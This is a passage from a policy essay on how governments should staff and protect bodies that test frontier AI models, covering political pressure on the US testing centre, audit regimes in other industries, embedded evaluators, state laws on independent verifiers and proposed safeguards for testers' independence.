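Liu estimates that building secure infrastructure takes nearly a third of the staff. For a body with 40 technical employees, that would be about 12 people who don't design tests or interpret results. A small testing body that doesn't budget for them will either test less than it planned or test unsafely.

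A government that hires a contractor to run tests is still exposed to the consequences if something goes wrong. It also gives another organization access to the model, and perhaps to a version without safeguards. The contract should therefore state which systems the agents may reach, who watches the logs, who can stop a run at night, and how soon the contractor must report an accident or a near miss. The government also needs someone who can inspect the network before the first test, because a contractor that has misconfigured its own system may report in good faith that everything is fine.

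An in-house team can stop a test without consulting a supplier, and it knows exactly which systems it has connected. AISI's experience shows that this isn't enough to prevent accidents. A government body investigating its own staff also has a stake in how the incident looks. The October practices recommend that independent outsiders assess an organization's containment and monitoring. For a classified test environment, those outsiders would also need clearances, so the government would have to find them at the same few laboratories and agencies or wait eight months.

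## Independence from industry and from ministers

Outside assessors and a government's own testers are both little use if the organization under review can choose, steer or silence them. For a body that tests frontier models, independence has at least four parts: independence from the firms whose models it tests, from elected politicians, and from government agencies that promote or use AI, and freedom to publish what it finds.

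Testers may be free to reach an honest conclusion but not to publish it. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, at first kept quiet about the Idaho tests of emergency cooling.

Each way of staffing the tests protects some of these parts and exposes others.

| Arrangement | Firms under test | Politicians | Agencies that promote or use AI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry (AISI, the US centre) | Public money, but access needs developers' consent | Ministers control budget and senior jobs | Exposed if the ministry also promotes AI | Ministers can stop it |
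| Separate agency (the French institute before 2025) | Mostly public money, and files that operators had to supply | Own director, but parliament can abolish it | Depends on who oversees it | Free to publish, within the law |
| US national laboratory under contract | Some laboratories also work with developers | Exposed through yearly budgets | The Energy Department promotes AI | Depends on the contract |
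| Evaluator that the developer hires | Developer pays and can end the work | Little direct exposure | Little direct exposure | Depends on the contract |

A unit inside a ministry is vulnerable to political influence because a minister can replace its head, whereas an evaluator paid by a developer is vulnerable to the developer, which can replace it. A government choosing between them has to judge whose influence would do more damage. In 2026, the US centre provided a good deal of evidence about political influence.

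### Pressure on the US centre

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed officials, but several news organizations with different sources describe the same trend.

In April the administration pushed out the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. That is a reasonable concern about someone who had recently worked at a company whose models the centre tests. But some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If those officials were right, Burns's removal subjected the centre to politics rather than protecting it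 from industry. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

At about the same time, officials restricted what the centre could publish. In May, White House officials told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, the week after President Trump signed the order on cyber testing, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre kept testing models internally. Hindustan Times also reports that some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

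The reason given for the halt was the work on the testing framework, which the agencies finished by early August. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing. The halt has therefore outlasted its stated reason, unless officials count later steps as part of the same work.

The framework is also secret from the public, although the companies under test have had a chance to influence it. By late July the White House had shared a draft with the leading developers and was collecting their comments, but the public had seen nothing by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October Democrats were still pressing the White House about it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the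 administration in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. In a separate letter that month, five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and a process set out in law. Part of their argument was that customers who fear a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

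In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. An informal reporting line is harder to check, because Congress and the developers may have no document showing who gives the instructions.

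None of these reports says that anyone has changed a finding, but critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials might alter or mute results to please the technology industry. Firms can lobby ministers, so political control can also give industry influence over the tests. In June, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

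### What closeness to power can buy

There is a reasonable case for bringing the centre closer to the White House. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Test results have little effect if the people who make decisions don't read them in time. The administration has told developers to withhold models, and it would be better to base such an instruction on the centre's tests than on a company's account of its own product.

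The evidence on money is mixed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", partly so that it could recruit talented people for short periods. He therefore already supported the centre when the plan to make its officials report to him became public. But the centre has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and the main attempt to raise this came from Congress. The House science committee had unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law with $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million and proposed that figure in an amendment. The committee's senior Democrat would have supported him, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly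 what the centre would need.

Congress would have to approve any large increase in the centre's funding, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. They may hesitate to give the centre more money because it answers informally to Trump's staff, or they may attach conditions.

The developers have also defended the centre. OpenAI asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked to officials about preserving its power. The company may simply respect the centre's work, or it may prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could delay its releases. Either way, a testing body has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests if they are among its influential defenders.

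AISI is just as close to ministers as the US centre, but it has a much larger budget and still publishes findings, as it did on Claude Mythos Preview. The Associated Press offers the comparison of the US government's road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. So a tester can belong to the executive and still publish, as long as ministers want it to. British ministers have so far allowed AISI to publish, but as a directorate of a ministry it would have little protection if they changed their minds.

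### Who audits in nine other industries

Governments have already had to decide how much checking to do themselves in other sectors. Stein and colleagues compared nine cases to find out what influences this choice. They chose sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and that have especially rapid innovation, judging by patents. The cases are the certification of civil aircraft, the approval of radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the monitoring of risky financial securities, large online platforms, and the cyber security of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. Most describe American practice, but the one on online platforms comes from the EU.

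The researchers then scored the conditions in each case. They measured uncertainty about the risks by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft, and took the likelihood and severity of harm to outsiders from a national risk register. They estimated the cost of checking from how invasive the audit was, and also scored the sensitivity of the information involved. They measured public concern by the number of Google News results over five years, and market concentration with a standard index. Finally, they compared these scores with how much public bodies did in each of the three steps of an audit, from design to judgement.

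Public bodies did more where potential harm, uncertainty, secrecy and checking costs were high, and where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, they were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies only judged the auditors.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend basing the choice of auditor on how dangerous, uncertain, secret and expensive to check the subject of an audit is. A public body or an auditor it appoints should handle subjects that score high, while for those that score low the government can pick whoever has the staff, skill and access to do the work most efficiently. Doing the critical audits would also help public institutes build expertise, and the institutes would review the work of private auditors. Private auditors would specialize in one or two fields and disclose their clients and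 funding. Developers would commit in advance to what they will do if a test goes badly.

The study explicitly does not measure whether any of the nine systems works. It relies on an earlier theory's assumption that oversight is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions. That is plausible, but the study can therefore show only what governments do, not that they are right. Nine cases are also few, and some of the measures are crude, since a long standard may only mean that its subject has many parts.

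A system can look largely public in a comparison like this one and still depend on the company under review, as in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators criticized how much the agency had delegated to Boeing.

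The study also focuses mainly on independence from the firms under audit. It counts public bodies among the most independent auditors, along with universities and civil society groups, but the trouble at the US centre does not fit that description. Secrecy is one reason for governments to do the testing themselves, but it also makes political interference harder for outsiders to detect. A government that follows the study's advice would therefore most need extra protection against interference by its own ministers when it runs the most sensitive tests.

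### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators are more independent of ministers, but most work on terms set by the developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe two common arrangements, in which a company either invites an outside evaluator or commissions and pays one. In both, the company largely controls what evaluators examine, who does the work and what the public learns.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and embed independent evaluators in their companies before releasing a model, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then agreed with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. This access could solve one of AISI's main problems, its lack of information about training. An embedded evaluator might read training records, watch a model change from week to week, and ask engineers about odd results.

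Access doesn't give the evaluators control, however. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten their independence. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or drop them altogether. An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming may therefore lose her place at the company if she presses the point.

The NRC's resident inspectors also work inside the plants they check, but the NRC pays them, and a plant's owner can't dismiss them for writing a critical report. Having evaluators work inside an AI company is useful as long as someone else employs them. They can still become sympathetic to the people they work with over time, so their employer should also move them between companies.

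Several American states have begun to regulate private evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures.

| State | Measure | What it does | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813, passed September 2026 | Lets the state designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods, with designation due by 2028 | Organizations that want the designation |
| California | AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | AI auditors |
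| Illinois | SB 315, July 2026 | Requires annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| Connecticut | HB 5222, May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs, which test against state standards | The state, which selects the IVOs |
| Virginia | HB 797, April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs are feasible and useful | A state commission |
| Ohio | HB 628, proposed December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for IVOs | Organizations that want the licence |

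Unlike California's scheme, the Illinois law requires large developers to undergo audits. They will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits. A developer couldn't avoid an audit by dismissing a demanding auditor, but it could look for a more lenient one unless the state's rules prevent this. Connecticut's pilot is smaller but uses the right selection method, in which the state picks the evaluators.

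Private audits can add to government testing if a public body is able to check them. They replace it if a developer offers its auditor's report instead of access to the model, which the developer is free to do where government access is voluntary. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated independent verification organizations at least as highly for catching real harms when combined with other oversight as when used alone.

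### Five safeguards

A fixed term would protect the head of a testing body from ministers who dislike a result. A five-year term with dismissal only for misconduct would have made it much harder to remove a director after four days. But this protection depends on the courts' willingness to enforce it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, about four years before his term was due to end. A fixed term also wouldn't prevent an informal request that the director report to the White House, so the law would also have to specify whom the director reports to.

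Industry fees, which Stein and colleagues would combine with public money, protect the budget. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the party that pays from the one that evaluates by having companies pay into a public fund and a public body choose the testers. At the $100 million a year that Obernolte has in mind, and with 20 models to test, fees covering the whole cost would come to $5 million per model. The law would have to require developers to pay, because few would volunteer at that price. The money would also have to reach the testers without the yearly vote in Congress that limits the NRC's spending.

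The best evidence on who should pay comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Stein and colleagues cite on auditor independence. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the central fund may not explain all of the improvement, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model. Still, the results suggest that the honesty of an audit depends a good deal on who chooses and pays the auditor.

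In July, according to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. The brokers fund the authority, and some of their representatives sit on its board. An AI version would depend less on Congress for money, but the firms it tested would help to run it.

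A duty to publish is the most direct answer to what happened at the US centre. France's expert institute published many of its opinions before the regulator decided. But even a legal duty to publish can fail. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must by law post its annual reports online, but in 2026 it restricted them to readers with a Defense Department identity card (Army Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to work out American weaknesses from the reports. The defence secretary's orders had already cut the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent.

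The law still made a difference, because members of Congress could cite a broken obligation when they demanded an explanation. Nobody has described a similar obligation on the US centre. A modest version would require a testing body to publish a list of every model it has tested, with the date and the subjects covered, even if the results stay secret. Fuller reports could have an unclassified summary and a classified annex, as the five senators suggested for the administration's reply to them.

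A statutory right of access to models mainly protects testers from the firms. Without it, a body depends on the firms' goodwill and may soften a report to be sure of getting the next model. The European AI Office has this right, but AISI and the US centre don't. The right does not protect testers from politicians, and might expose them to more political pressure, because a body that can hold up a valuable product attracts more lobbying of the ministers above it.

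Limits on moving to industry address the temptation to please a future employer, but they make recruitment harder. AISI and the US centre both rely on people who come for a few years and then leave, and a long ban on working for developers would put many of them off. A testing body can require new arrivals to sell their shares and keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two. This is awkward for a small team if several of its specialists came from the same company.

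A departing tester may have seen several companies' unreleased models, which makes her valuable to their rivals. Six months of paid leave before she starts a new job would make much of what she knows out of date, because at the recent pace the leading model would change nearly four times in that period. If 50 testers a year left a body like AISI, all on its top salary of £145,000, the leave would cost about £3.6 million, or between 5 and 6 percent of AISI's annual budget.
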